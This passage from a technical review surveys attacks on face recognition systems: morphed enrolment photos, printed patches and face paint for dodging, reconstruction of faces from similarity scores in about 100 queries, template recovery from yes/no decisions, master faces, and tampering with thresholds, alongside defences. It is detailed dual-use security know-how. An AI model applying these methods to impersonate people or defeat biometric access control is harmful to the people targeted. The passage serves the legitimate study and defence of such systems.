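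They also describe an attack on enrolment. Some attendance systems let employees submit their own photographs, so an employee who wants to let an outsider in could submit an altered photograph that resembles both of them. In the example, the outsider's ordinary photograph scored below 15% against each of the employee's three photographs on Aliyun's search service, whose default threshold was 67.87%. The altered photograph scored 72%, 73% and 69% against the same three, which met the 69% that Aliyun recommends for adding an image to a person's record. Another photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the new entry, enough for the system to admit the outsider as the employee.

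This is a single case, so it doesn't provide a success rate. The result is plausible because two people's caps can overlap. In tests on FaceNet, Huang et al. found that a loss of 2 to 3 points in average similarity to one person allowed a gain of 6 to 9 points in similarity to the other.

### What a camera adds

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on attacks that take place in front of the camera. A physical attack starts as a digital pattern, becomes an object or a beam of light, and turns back into pixels when the camera records it. Each conversion loses information. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and paper and fabric hold ink differently. The camera then resamples the pattern, and the result depends on the person's distance and angle and on the lighting.

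A faint change to every pixel is unlikely to survive this, and the attacker cannot alter the wall behind them. Physical attacks therefore make a stronger change but confine it to an object or a region of the face. To keep it working as conditions vary, the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated conditions. For impersonation, this gives

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[\cos\Big(f\big(r((1-M)\odot x+M\odot p)\big),\,t_{\text{victim}}\Big)\Big]$$

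where *p* is the pattern, and *M* is 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 elsewhere. Each *r* is a random combination of conditions, such as a slight turn of the head or dimmer light, and 𝔼 is the average over all of them. For dodging, the attacker uses their own template and looks for the lowest average. Many attacks add terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

Wang and colleagues group the attacks by medium into disguises, infrared attacks and illumination attacks. Disguises include glasses, hats, masks, stickers and makeup. Infrared attacks use light that people cannot see but some sensors record. They are mostly useful for dodging, and cameras with infrared filters block many of them. Illumination attacks change the visible light on the face, sometimes by projecting a pattern onto it. Some alternate the projected frames so quickly that a bystander barely notices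 it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a more recent example, ProjAttacker, which projects a three-dimensional adversarial mask but needs special equipment and controlled lighting.

The best-known early disguise is a pair of printed eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues presented in 2016. They designed the frames with full knowledge of the target model, and Wang and colleagues note that the glasses did not work against later state-of-the-art models. AdvHat (2019) used a printed sticker on a hat, designed against a known ArcFace model. The survey lists AdvHat as an impersonation attack in one place and as only a dodging attack in another.

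### A printed patch on the forehead

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch for dodging. Their software used only the similarity scores of an ArcFace surrogate, not its gradients. It repeatedly tried random additions to the pattern and kept the one that lowered the score most. The paper reports about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another. FaceNet and SphereFace were not used in the design and served as unknown targets.

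The researchers first added the patch digitally to photographs from LFW. For comparison, they covered the forehead with a plain rectangle or a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs that fell below the threshold.

| Forehead covering | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
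| Optimised patch | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |

The patch transferred, but the 86.4% success rate on FaceNet overstates the effect of the optimisation. Another person's forehead already defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of cases, so the optimised pattern added about 18 percentage points, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

In the physical test, ten participants wore a printed patch and walked towards a camera, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. Each person appeared in 60-second videos indoors and outdoors. Kaznacheev and colleagues compared every frame with a database containing images of strangers and ten reference images of each participant, and counted how often the model identified the wrong person. ArcFace was wrong in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

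The paper gives no equivalent figures for participants with a bare forehead or a plain patch, so readers cannot tell how much of FaceNet's failure comes from the pattern rather than the covering, the movement or the camera. The frame counts may also overstate how well the attack would work in use. ArcFace still identified the right person in 28% to 37% of frames, and a surveillance system that checks many frames of the same person may need only a few correct ones. The researchers warn that people would probably notice the patch, and they did not test it on a commercial system.

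### Painted faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested dodging with broad stripes and chevrons that a person can paint on their face in five to ten minutes. They optimised the width, angle and colours of each pattern to find designs that would work on any face and transfer between models. They photographed 20 participants unpainted, with a random pattern and with two optimised patterns. The 1,120 photographs covered five poses and two distances, under consistent lighting.

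Across ten open models, average accuracy was 99.5% on unpainted faces and 94.9% with the random pattern. The best optimised pattern, a set of chevrons, reduced it to 80.2%. About a quarter of the 19-point drop may come from paint in general, and the rest from the design. Simulations had suggested a much larger effect. When an image generator painted the same chevrons onto photographs, average accuracy fell to 26.2%.

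The models behind the average also differed widely. With the chevrons, accuracy fell to 48.7% and 55.3% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on five of the ten models. One of those five was TransFace, the model used to optimise the pattern. The test conditions favoured the recognition models, because the photographs were of good quality and all the pictures of each participant were taken on the same day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect the paint to work better in searches of very large galleries, where the system has to separate many more people, but they did not test this.

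FaceNet was the hardest model to fool in the impersonation test of *Adv-TGD*, but it was easier to dodge than ArcFace in the patch videos and was the weakest model in the paint study. The versions and thresholds differed, but the findings are compatible. FaceNet seems sensitive to covered or painted skin, which makes dodging easier, while impersonation becomes less effective than dodging does when the target model has little in common with the surrogate models.

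### What a liveness check can detect

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Depending on the sensor, it may look for the texture of paper, the glare of a screen, a lack of depth or an absence of natural movement. Someone wearing face paint or patterned glasses still has a real face that moves and blinks, so the check may not flag them. Objects that cover more of the face may be easier to detect. Huang et al. point out that AT3D, an attack that uses 3D-printed masks, leaves clearly visible edges. The texture of a flat paper patch could also reveal it, although a detector trained on full-face prints and masks might not react to so small an area.

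Very little of the evidence covers face recognition and liveness detection together. Kaznacheev and colleagues and Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their images only on recognition models. Wang and colleagues list AT3D among four attacks that researchers tried on complete systems, such as phones and apps with built-in cameras. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say AT3D can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing defences, but they don't report how often it evades both at once.

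The separate rates for matching the victim and passing the liveness check are not enough to work out how often an attack does both. Suppose a mask matches the victim in 60% of attempts and passes the liveness check in 30%. It could do both in anywhere from 0% to 30% of attempts, and would do both in 18% if the outcomes were independent. The changes that make a mask match better might also make it easier to detect, in which case the true figure would be below 18%.

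An impersonator has to pass both the liveness check and the face match, but a person trying to avoid recognition can go unmatched just by failing the liveness check. Several participants in the paint study said that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, while wearing an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that a strict matching threshold was the cause. These reports are anecdotal and uncounted, and the phones may have stayed locked because some check other than the match failed.

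## What can an attacker learn from similarity scores?

An attacker who can submit faces and read the similarity scores may not need a photograph of the victim, as an impersonator who relies on transfer does. Each score measures how far the victim's hidden template is from a face the attacker knows. With enough scores, the attacker can estimate the template and generate a face whose embedding is close to it.

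If a known face has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the template, the template lies about 73 degrees from that face's embedding. On an ordinary globe with the known face at the north pole, the template must lie on a single line of latitude. A score from a second face gives another circle, and the two circles cross at no more than two points. On a sphere in 512 dimensions, two scores leave far more possible positions, but each further independent score still reduces the dimension of that set by one.

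### Hill climbing

The earliest attacks used much less of this information. In hill climbing, as Adler describes it, software submits a test image, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score rises. After many rounds the image matches. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) credits the first version to Soutar. Adler (2003) applied the idea to face recognition, altering a candidate photograph with eigenfaces, which are standard patterns of variation between faces. The final image scored highly against the original and showed most of its essential features. Encrypting the stored template did not prevent the attack, which needed only the scores.

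A hill-climbing attacker learns from each query only whether the score went up, so the attack takes many queries. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (2025) cites 900 rounds for a template of just 100 numbers, and the attacker has to start again for every new victim. Against deep-learning models, Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021) needed 50,000 queries to reconstruct faces from similarity scores alone in *Darker than Black-Box*. Park and colleagues reduced the number to 4,000 in 2023, and Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) to 100 in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*. DarkerBB, the method in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), again needed tens of thousands.

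Kim and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, which they published in August 2026. The table gives their figures in order of date.

| Year | Attack | Attacker receives | Queries per face | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Earlier attack by Razzhigaev's group | Embeddings | 300,000 | Mean cosine 0.90 |
| 2021 | *Darker than Black-Box* | Scores | 50,000 | Mean cosine 0.98 |
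| 2023 | Park and colleagues | Scores | 4,000 | 96.25% success at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 |
| 2024 | *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* | Scores | 100 | 13.9% success at Amazon's threshold of 90 |
| 2025 | DarkerBB | Scores | 20,000 | Mean cosine 0.97 |
| 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Scores | 100 | 92.8% success at Amazon's threshold of 99 |

The 2020 attack received the embeddings themselves, which made its problem easier, yet it used more queries. The DarkerBB paper reports about 40,000 queries per image, twice the figure in the comparison. The longer attacks also produce a better copy, with a mean cosine of 0.97 or 0.98, which is almost the original embedding, while a 100-query attack is meant only to cross the threshold. When Kim and colleagues limited DarkerBB and the 4,000-query attack to 100 queries, each succeeded about 1% of the time or less, even at looser thresholds.

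### From scores to equations

The 100-query attacks replace the climb with algebra. Let *xᵢ* be the embedding of the attacker's *i*-th query face and *y* the hidden template, both of length 1. The score is then

$$s_i = x_i\cdot y = x_{i,1}\,y_1 + x_{i,2}\,y_2+\dots+x_{i,512}\,y_{512}$$

An attacker who knows the query embeddings only has to find the 512 numbers of *y*. Rahimi and colleagues point out that 512 linearly independent queries give 512 linear equations, which determine the template exactly. No query depends on the result of an earlier one, so the attacker can choose them all in advance and reuse them for every victim. In 2006, before deep learning changed the field, Mohanty and colleagues also recovered templates by solving equations built from scores.

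With fewer queries, many different vectors fit the scores, and the attacker takes the shortest:

$$\hat y = A^{+}s$$

Here *A* is a table with one query embedding in each row, *s* is the list of scores, and *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A*, a standard tool for systems with too few equations. The attacker estimates the target embedding's components along the directions they have measured and sets the rest to zero.

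If a template is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and an attacker submits two query faces whose embeddings point along the first two axes, the scores are 0.6 and 0.64. The attacker sets the third number to zero because it wasn't measured, and the resulting estimate, (0.6, 0.64, 0), has a cosine of 0.88 with the true template. Because the template has length 1, the attacker could work out that the third number is either 0.48 or −0.48, but not which. Guessing the wrong sign would reduce the cosine to 0.54, so zero is the safer choice.

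In 512 dimensions, 100 scores leave much more unmeasured. The squares of a template's 512 numbers add up to 1, so if templates pointed in random directions, any 100 perpendicular directions would hold 100/512 of that total on average. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* gives the resulting rule: with *k* queries and *d* dimensions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the template is

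$$\sqrt{k/d}=\sqrt{100/512}\approx 0.44$$

Reaching a threshold of τ would take about *d*τ² queries, or 139 for a threshold of 0.52. But real faces are concentrated in part of the sphere, so an attacker who measures the directions in which faces vary most can use the same 100 queries to reach a higher similarity score than the rule gives.

### From an estimate to a face

The equations require the target model's embeddings of the query faces, and a black-box attacker does not have them. The attacker uses a surrogate's embeddings instead. This can work because well-trained models keep roughly the same distances between faces, even when the individual numbers in their embeddings have nothing in common. Two maps of a city may use different grids and still agree on how far the station is from the harbour. In the notation of *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026),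 the assumption is

$$\langle F_T(v_i),F_T(b)\rangle\approx\langle F_L(v_i),F_L(b)\rangle$$

where *F*_T is the target model, *F*_L the attacker's local surrogate, *vᵢ* a query face and *b* the victim's face. The left side is the score that the service returns. By putting it into equations built from the surrogate's embeddings, the attacker finds roughly where the surrogate would place the victim.

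The score attack produces an approximate template without a theft, but the attacker still needs a photograph to submit. Template inversion, also called a face reconstruction attack, turns an embedding back into a face. Mai, Cao and colleagues studied it for deep models in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017). In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024), Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel used a large model trained on faces to generate the reconstruction. Someone who steals a template database can also apply template inversion to it directly.

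Replacing the stored template would not undo the damage. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* notes that the old template and embeddings near it can still match the replacement, because a new photograph of the same person gives an embedding close to the old one.

### Why 100 queries used to fail at strict thresholds

The 2024 attack worked at moderate thresholds but almost never at strict ones. Kim and colleagues traced this to three errors. The surrogate and target models compute different distances between faces, 100 queries leave many directions unmeasured, and the reconstructed face's embedding differs slightly from the one the attacker was aiming for.

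To find out how much each error mattered, they ran the 2024 attack on photographs from LFW and removed the errors one after another. Attacking the surrogate itself removed the mismatch between models. Scoring the estimated embedding directly, without first turning it into a picture, removed the reconstruction error. Finally, they still used 100 directions but chose those that capture the most variation among faces, which reduces the error from unmeasured directions but does not eliminate it.

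| Errors still present | Mean cosine with the victim's template |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 |
| Unmeasured directions and imperfect reconstruction | 0.46 |
| Unmeasured directions | 0.53 |
| Unmeasured directions, with the best choice of 100 | 0.64 |

With all three errors present, about 0.2% of the reconstructed faces passed the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. In the last row, more than 97% of the estimates passed. All three errors contributed to the earlier failure. On average, the mismatch lowers the similarity score by 0.13, the reconstruction by 0.07 and the poorer choice of directions by 0.11. With a threshold near 0.52, an attacker has to reduce all three.

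### What 100 queries can do now

The 2026 attack does this with a better reconstruction model, better directions and a correction for the mismatch. Kim and colleagues tested it on Amazon's Rekognition service at the law-enforcement threshold of 99. With 100 scores per victim, the reconstructed face matched in 92.80% of cases on LFW, 95.24% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal photographs with profiles, and 96.87% on AgeDB, which pairs photographs taken at different ages. They re-ran the 2024 attack on the same version of the service, and it succeeded in 0.33%, 0.14% and 0.17% of cases on the three datasets, respectively.

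Better directions alone raised success on LFW from 0.33% to 46.68%. Adding the correction raised it to 56.10%, and the new reconstruction model accounted for the rest of the increase. At a threshold of 99, success stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply. At thresholds of 80 and 90, it was already close to 100% with 60 queries.

The figure of 100 doesn't include the scores needed for the correction, which relies on the target's scores for all 4,950 pairs of the attacker's own 100 query faces. An attacker needs to collect these only once per service, but must have an account or another way to get scores for arbitrary pairs. On the two open models for which the effect is clearest, the correction made little difference and sometimes lowered success slightly, so it may matter mainly for commercial services.

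The researchers also attacked three open models as black boxes, with thresholds set for an FMR of one in a million. On LFW, the success rate was 32.63% against ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the surrogate in design, training data and training loss. (An earlier passage in the paper gives 20% for what seems to be the same test.) The rate was 89.27% against TopoFR and about 85% against SphereFace-R, both higher than the 76.83% in a white-box attack on the surrogate itself. Kim and colleagues found that the embeddings of those two models cluster more closely around the measured directions, which seems to outweigh the models' mismatch with the surrogate.

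These rates depend heavily on thresholds that may be too high. As the FMR falls from one in 100 to one in 100,000, ViT-KPRPE's estimated threshold rises by about 0.05 with each tenfold reduction, reaching 0.30. The next tenfold reduction, to one in a million, raises it by 0.22, to 0.52. Some mislabelled photographs could cause a jump like this, because so few pairs determine the last threshold. The attack succeeded in 99.63% of cases at the threshold of 0.30 and 50% at 0.52, where the model accepted only 32% of genuine pairs on AgeDB. A reconstructed face can match the enrolled picture better than a second real photograph does because the attacker aims at that picture's embedding, and ageing or a turned head does not move the result away from it.

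The reconstructed faces barely resemble the victims to a human viewer. They are also small, at 128 by 128 pixels, although all of them passed Amazon's face detector. Another reconstruction model produced larger and more realistic faces, which still succeeded in 53.92% of cases at the threshold of 99.

Kim and colleagues submitted every image digitally, with no camera and no liveness check. Some evidence suggests that reconstructions can also work when shown to a camera. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* cites an experiment in which researchers printed reconstructed faces or showed them on a tablet, and about 85% fooled the recognition system. However, those reconstructions came from known templates, so they did not include the errors introduced by estimating a template from 100 queries. For now, the 92.8% figure applies to services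 that accept uploaded images, or to attackers who can bypass the camera and inject an image directly.

### A face of someone else that still matches

The scores can also help an attacker who wants a picture that matches a template but clearly shows a different kind of person. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* observes that the embeddings of faces with a shared attribute, such as gender or race, contain a smaller sphere within the full embedding sphere. The attack projects the victim's template onto that smaller sphere to get the closest embedding that should still have the chosen attribute, then reconstructs a face from it. If the smaller sphere spans 100 of the 512 dimensions, the rule above predicts a cosine similarity of about 0.44 between the projection and the template. This exceeds the usual thresholds of many open models, which the paper puts at no more than 0.34.

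The method sends all 100 query faces in a single batch. An attempt counted as a success only if the new face matched the target and had the chosen attribute. On FairFace, at Amazon's default threshold of 80, 93.87% of attempts to generate a male face for a female target succeeded, as did 91.00% of attempts to generate a female face for a male target. At a threshold of 99, the rates fell to 13.70% and 12.33%. In a separate test with 500 people from CelebA-HQ, the success rate at 99 ranged from 8.6% to 41.0%, depending on the attribute.

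Without scores, the same method had to build faces on the surrogate alone, and on FairFace these succeeded in 0.01% of attempts or fewer. Models agree less about the non-Caucasian faces that make up most of FairFace, because such faces are rarer in training sets. The target's scores let the attacker correct for this disagreement. Scores helped less on LFW, where the surrogate is more reliable, and on Tencent's service one transfer attack did better than the version with queries.

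The researchers also generated profile pictures from their own selfies and registered them on popular dating apps. Although the pictures differed from the researchers in obvious ways, such as gender, the researchers completed the apps' live face verification as themselves and received verification badges. A liveness check does not prevent this attack, because the person in front of the camera is real and the false face is in the reference picture. The paper presents these as demonstrations and does not report a success rate.

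The 2024, 2025 and 2026 attacks come from overlapping teams that all include Jae Hong Seo, so their commercial results do not independently confirm one another. Other groups have confirmed the underlying algebra. In *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, the attacker used between 50 and 192 scores to recover a 512-number template accurately enough to pass strict thresholds. That attacker was a service provider with a model similar to the system's own, so model mismatch was less of an obstacle.

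### Encrypting, hiding or rounding the scores

The same experiment also targeted homomorphic encryption, a newer form of template encryption that lets a server compare two encrypted templates without decrypting either. Many such systems then decrypt the score to compare it with the threshold, because doing that step under encryption is slow. The provider who receives the decrypted score can use it in the same equations as before, so encryption protects the templates from this attack only if the scores stay encrypted too. In a one-to-many system, a provider could enrol synthetic faces once and then receive a full set of scores for every person who later searches the database.

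Returning only a yes or a no removes the equations, at least in their simple form. Rahimi and colleagues showed how an attacker can rebuild them. The embeddings that match a template form a ball around it, and the attacker first tries different embeddings until the system accepts one. From that point, they move in a random direction until the system rejects the result, then repeatedly halve the gap between the last acceptance and the last rejection to find the edge of the ball. All such edge points *qᵢ* are equally far from the template *f*, so subtracting the equation for one point from the equation for another leaves

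$$2\,(q_i-q_j)\cdot f=\|q_i\|^2-\|q_j\|^2$$

This is linear again, and the unknown radius has dropped out. With *d* + 1 edge points, the attacker can solve for the template. If each point takes *P* halvings, the expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}}+P\,(d+1)$$

Recovering a 512-dimensional template with ten halvings per dimension takes about 6,100 attempts at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, and just over a million at an FMR of one in a million. The system accepted faces reconstructed from the recovered templates more than 98% of the time.

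Hiding the scores is still worthwhile. The attacker then needs thousands of queries or more instead of 100, and a limit on attempts can stop that. The binary attack also requires submitting embeddings the attacker has designed, which someone who can only upload photographs cannot do directly. The attacker must also get one false acceptance before the reconstruction begins. The later queries then produce an accurate template that the attacker can use again, possibly against stricter systems.

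Kim and colleagues object that hidden scores remain visible to insiders, such as developers who can read a service's raw responses. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* adds that returning only decisions may conflict with a right to explanation under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The paper cites no ruling, and an explanation would not necessarily require a precise score for every attempt.

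Rounding the scores is an older compromise. According to Adler, BioAPI, a standard for biometric software, specified coarse scores as a protection against hill climbing. Small improvements then leave the score unchanged, so the attacker gets no guidance. But *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) found that coarse scores were not enough to prevent reconstruction. DarkerBB, however, does need fine-grained scores.

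A rough calculation suggests that moderate rounding would not stop the linear attack either. The calculation uses the best case from the error analysis, a cosine of 0.64 from 100 directions, and assumes that the scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.064. Rounding every score to the nearest 0.1 turns more than half of them into zeros but lowers the cosine only to about 0.58. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 lowers it to about 0.44, below the strict thresholds. Commercial scales could behave differently. If a scale gives nearly every stranger a score close to zero, rounding would remove much more of the information the attacker needs.

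Adding random noise to the scores would also make the estimate worse, but it would make the system less accurate if the system bases its decisions on the noisy score. The noise would have to stay the same whenever someone repeats a query. Otherwise the attacker could submit the same face many times and average the noise away.

### Changing the model's geometry

Under the *d*τ² rule, longer embeddings and stricter thresholds increase the number of queries an attacker needs, but the gain is limited. For evenly spread templates, doubling the embedding to 1,024 numbers raises the requirement at a threshold of 0.52 from 139 queries to 277. Raising the threshold on an existing model mostly makes it reject more genuine users.

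Two other defences change how the model arranges faces. The first trains the model to spread templates more evenly, so that no choice of 100 directions captures as much of them. Kim and colleagues tested such a model with the same network design as TopoFR and SphereFace-R. The part of a template outside the measured directions had an average length of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for TopoFR and 0.69 for SphereFace-R. That corresponds to a best possible cosine of about 0.56, down from 0.68 and 0.73. The attack's success rate fell to 41.33%, roughly half its rate against those models.

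The second defence makes the model's distances differ from those of open models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* introduced a prototype that changes the ArcFace loss in two ways. It applies a margin to other people's centres as well as the person's own, and it computes the cosine separately on two random halves of the embedding. Photographs of one person then lie closer together, so the system can use a higher threshold without rejecting as many of them. In the paper's test, reconstructed faces matched the prototype in 2.5% to 15.5% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for two ordinary models. When Kim and colleagues tried their stronger attack on a model with this defence, it succeeded in 0.13% of cases at an FMR of one in a million.

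Kim and colleagues give no genuine match rate for either defended model, so it is unclear how much these defences reduce accuracy. A low attack success rate means little if the model also rejects many genuine pairs. For example, four adversarially trained models reduced the success rate of the 2025 attack to 0%, but at an FMR of one in 1,000 they accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs on LFW. A fifth model, with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes, accepted 84% of genuine pairs, but the attack succeeded against it in 76% to 91% of cases.

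The tests of both geometric defences also used the attacker's original surrogate. An attacker who knew how the operator had trained the model could train a surrogate the same way, and the two models might then produce much more similar distances between faces. The 0.13% was measured against an attacker whose surrogate had not been matched in this way. Spreading the templates should hold up better against a matched surrogate, because such a surrogate does not measure the missing directions, but the attacker can still compensate with more queries.

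## How can the decision threshold be exploited or moved?

An attacker who reconstructs a face targets one victim and needs that victim's similarity scores. An attacker who will accept any account needs neither a specific victim nor their scores, because some faces match far more people than expected from the false match rate (FMR). An attacker with access to the system can also, for example, lower the threshold, shift a stored template towards their own face, or alter the model so that chosen people match.

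### Faces that match many people

The FMR is an average over pairs of strangers. At a rate of one in a thousand, every face might match one stranger in a thousand, or most faces might match nobody while a few match one stranger in twenty. Those few would lie where embeddings crowd together. A master face is an artificial image built to land in such a crowded region, and its coverage is the share of enrolled people whom it matches:

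$$\text{coverage}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i:\cos(f(x),t_i)\ge\tau\,\}$$

Here *t*₁ to *t*_N are the stored templates and τ is the threshold. An attacker with several attempts can prepare several master faces, and their joint coverage is the share of people who match at least one. A random photograph's expected coverage equals the FMR, so nine random photographs should together cover at most nine times the FMR on average.

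*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of master faces to "MasterPrints", fingerprints that exploit phone sensors too small to read a whole finger. Huy Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea to faces in 2020. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander, 2021) followed with the best-known results. Its software generated faces with the image generator StyleGAN and counted how many people in the LFW test set each one matched. Because this count changes in whole steps and provides no gradient, the software used an evolutionary search, repeatedly generating a batch of faces, keeping those that matched the most people and varying them. In some cases, a single face matched more than 20% of the people in LFW at an FMR of one in a thousand.

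Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, simulated showing master faces to a camera and found that the faces could generally still match. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), one 3D master face matched more than 32% of the people in a collection of 3D scans. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) started from a photograph of the attacker's choice and produced nine versions that look identical to a human viewer but match different groups of people.

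### Do master faces work on newer models?

Terhörst and colleagues objected that the early tests used old models and small test sets. Shmelkin and colleagues had attacked Dlib, SphereFace and FaceNet. Their highest coverage figures, over 40% with ten faces, came from tests on the same people and model they had used in the search. When they tested on different people, coverage was between 17% and 22%.

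Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces on six newer models, including ArcFace, using three test collections. At an FMR of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, which is roughly chance level, since a random face would match about 0.1% of images. The researchers also calculated what share of people a master face could match if a model separated everybody perfectly, so that no two enrolled people matched each other. At one fixed threshold, it could match 12.5% of people with embeddings on a circle and 7.5% with embeddings on an ordinary sphere, and they estimate that the share becomes insignificant in the high-dimensional spaces that real models use.

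These findings do not contradict the earlier ones, because Terhörst and colleagues tested old images on new models and did not try to build a master face for ArcFace.

*Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security* (Nazari, 2026), a single-author technical report without peer review, tested whether a few embeddings could match many people. Nazari divided LFW's 5,749 people into nine clusters and searched each cluster for the embedding that matched the most people. CosFace, one of the six models, uses an angular margin much like ArcFace's. It classified 99.65% of LFW's test pairs correctly, yet the nine embeddings together matched 47.2% of the people, or about 2,700. The best single embedding matched 9.3%. With a different face detector and the same rule for setting the threshold, accuracy was 99.58%, but the share of people matched was only 0.23%.

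The table gives the coverage of nine embeddings, in percent, for two face detectors and two ways of rounding the threshold.

| Model | MTCNN, stricter threshold | RetinaFace, looser threshold | RetinaFace, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 47.2 | 24.6 | 0.23 |
| ArcFace | 45.7 | 21.4 | 0.45 |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 32.3 | 22.5 | 0.37 |
| AdaFace-ViT | 6.6 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 37.3 | 58.1 | 41.4 |
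| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 24.2 | 34.8 | 25.6 |

Both thresholds are meant to give an FMR of one in a thousand, which LFW is too small to measure. Each of the test's ten parts has 300 pairs of different people, so the lowest measurable rate above zero is one in 300. With RetinaFace, rounding the target down to zero gave CosFace a threshold equivalent to a cosine of 0.36, and rounding it up gave 0.20.

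At the stricter threshold, the nine embeddings matched about 13 people. Nine random faces would match around 50 at a true FMR of one in a thousand, so the true FMR must have been much lower, and much of the drop in coverage is the normal effect of a stricter threshold. At the looser threshold, nine random faces would match up to 3% of people, and the nine embeddings matched about eight times that share. The looser threshold reduced the share of genuine pairs that CosFace rejected only slightly, from 0.83% to 0.80%.

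Nazari does not establish why the face detector matters so much. One likely reason is that the MTCNN software came from the same developer as the FaceNet models, while CosFace and ArcFace were probably trained on faces aligned differently. The embeddings of badly aligned faces could crowd together on the sphere. This would also explain why changing the detector had little effect on FaceNet.

The 47.2% probably overestimates coverage of new people, because Nazari measured it on the same people the search had used. An attacker would also need the model and a photograph for each embedding. When the software turned the embeddings into pictures, 88% to 97% of the coverage survived under MTCNN, but only 32% to 55% survived under RetinaFace.

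Nazari also found that, even with the strictest settings, one embedding could nearly always match any two, three or four people picked at random, and takes this as evidence of crowding. Perfectly spread embeddings would allow it too, because the caps around their templates overlap. If *N* templates all lie at right angles to one another, their average, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 1/√*N* with each of them. One embedding can therefore match all of them as long as

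$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\ge\tau,\quad\text{or}\quad N\le\frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

At a threshold of 0.36 that allows seven people, and at 0.52 it allows three. The same geometry makes morphing attacks possible.

### Master faces with only a few attempts

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* considers an outsider who knows nothing about the enrolled person, has 5 to 30 attempts, and receives only a yes or no for each. The system runs on a commercial face recognition service that the attacker can also buy. The attacker uses the service to score their own collection of photographs, infers from the scores how it arranges faces, and builds master faces based on that arrangement. The scores cost about $100 on Amazon's Rekognition.

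At an FMR of one in 10,000, five random faces matched 0.049% of the people in LFW on Amazon's service, and five master faces matched 0.143%. On ElasticFace, an open model for which the researchers used exact cosines, the figures were 0.054% and 0.441%. The largest improvement over random faces was 9.5-fold, at an FMR of one in 100,000, but the master faces' match rate there was 0.076%, or about six photographs.

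The study also built master faces on another model, without using the target's scores. On ElasticFace, these matched 0.090% of people with five attempts and 1.18% with 30, compared with 0.054% and 0.325% for random faces. This suggests that master faces can transfer to a modern model to some extent. On Amazon's service, however, the five transferred faces did no better than random ones.

A rate of 0.143% gives poor odds against any particular person. It is more useful at a door that compares each visitor with everybody enrolled. With 1,000 people enrolled, and assuming independent matches, the chance that at least one of the five faces opens the door is

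$$1-(1-0.00143)^{1000}\approx 0.76$$

or 76%, compared with 39% for five random faces. The researchers used digital images and did not attack a live system. As a defence, they suggest that services add noise to the scores they return.

### Lowering the threshold

Someone with access to a system's settings can simply change the threshold. Suppose that the scores of strangers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.11. The FMR is then the share of the distribution above the threshold:

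$$\text{FMR}(\tau)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{0.11}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. At a threshold of 0.52, the FMR is about one in a million. At 0.30 it is about three in a thousand, nearly 3,000 times higher. (The spread of 0.11 is an assumption that gives a realistic rate at 0.52, and real scores need not be normal.)

Genuine users would not notice the lower threshold, because everyone who scored above 0.52 still matches and a few people the system used to reject now get in. But an attacker with 300 accomplices could expect about one of them to match a given victim by chance. The 100-query reconstruction attack of 2024, whose faces had an average cosine of 0.33 with the victim's template, would probably succeed more than half the time instead of 0.2% of the time.

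A lowered threshold is easier to spot in identification, because a search of a million people would return about 3,000 wrong candidates instead of one, unless the software shows only the top few. Raising the threshold helps someone on a watch list avoid being matched. A missed match prompts no complaints, and staff who rarely see a genuine alarm may not notice that one is missing.

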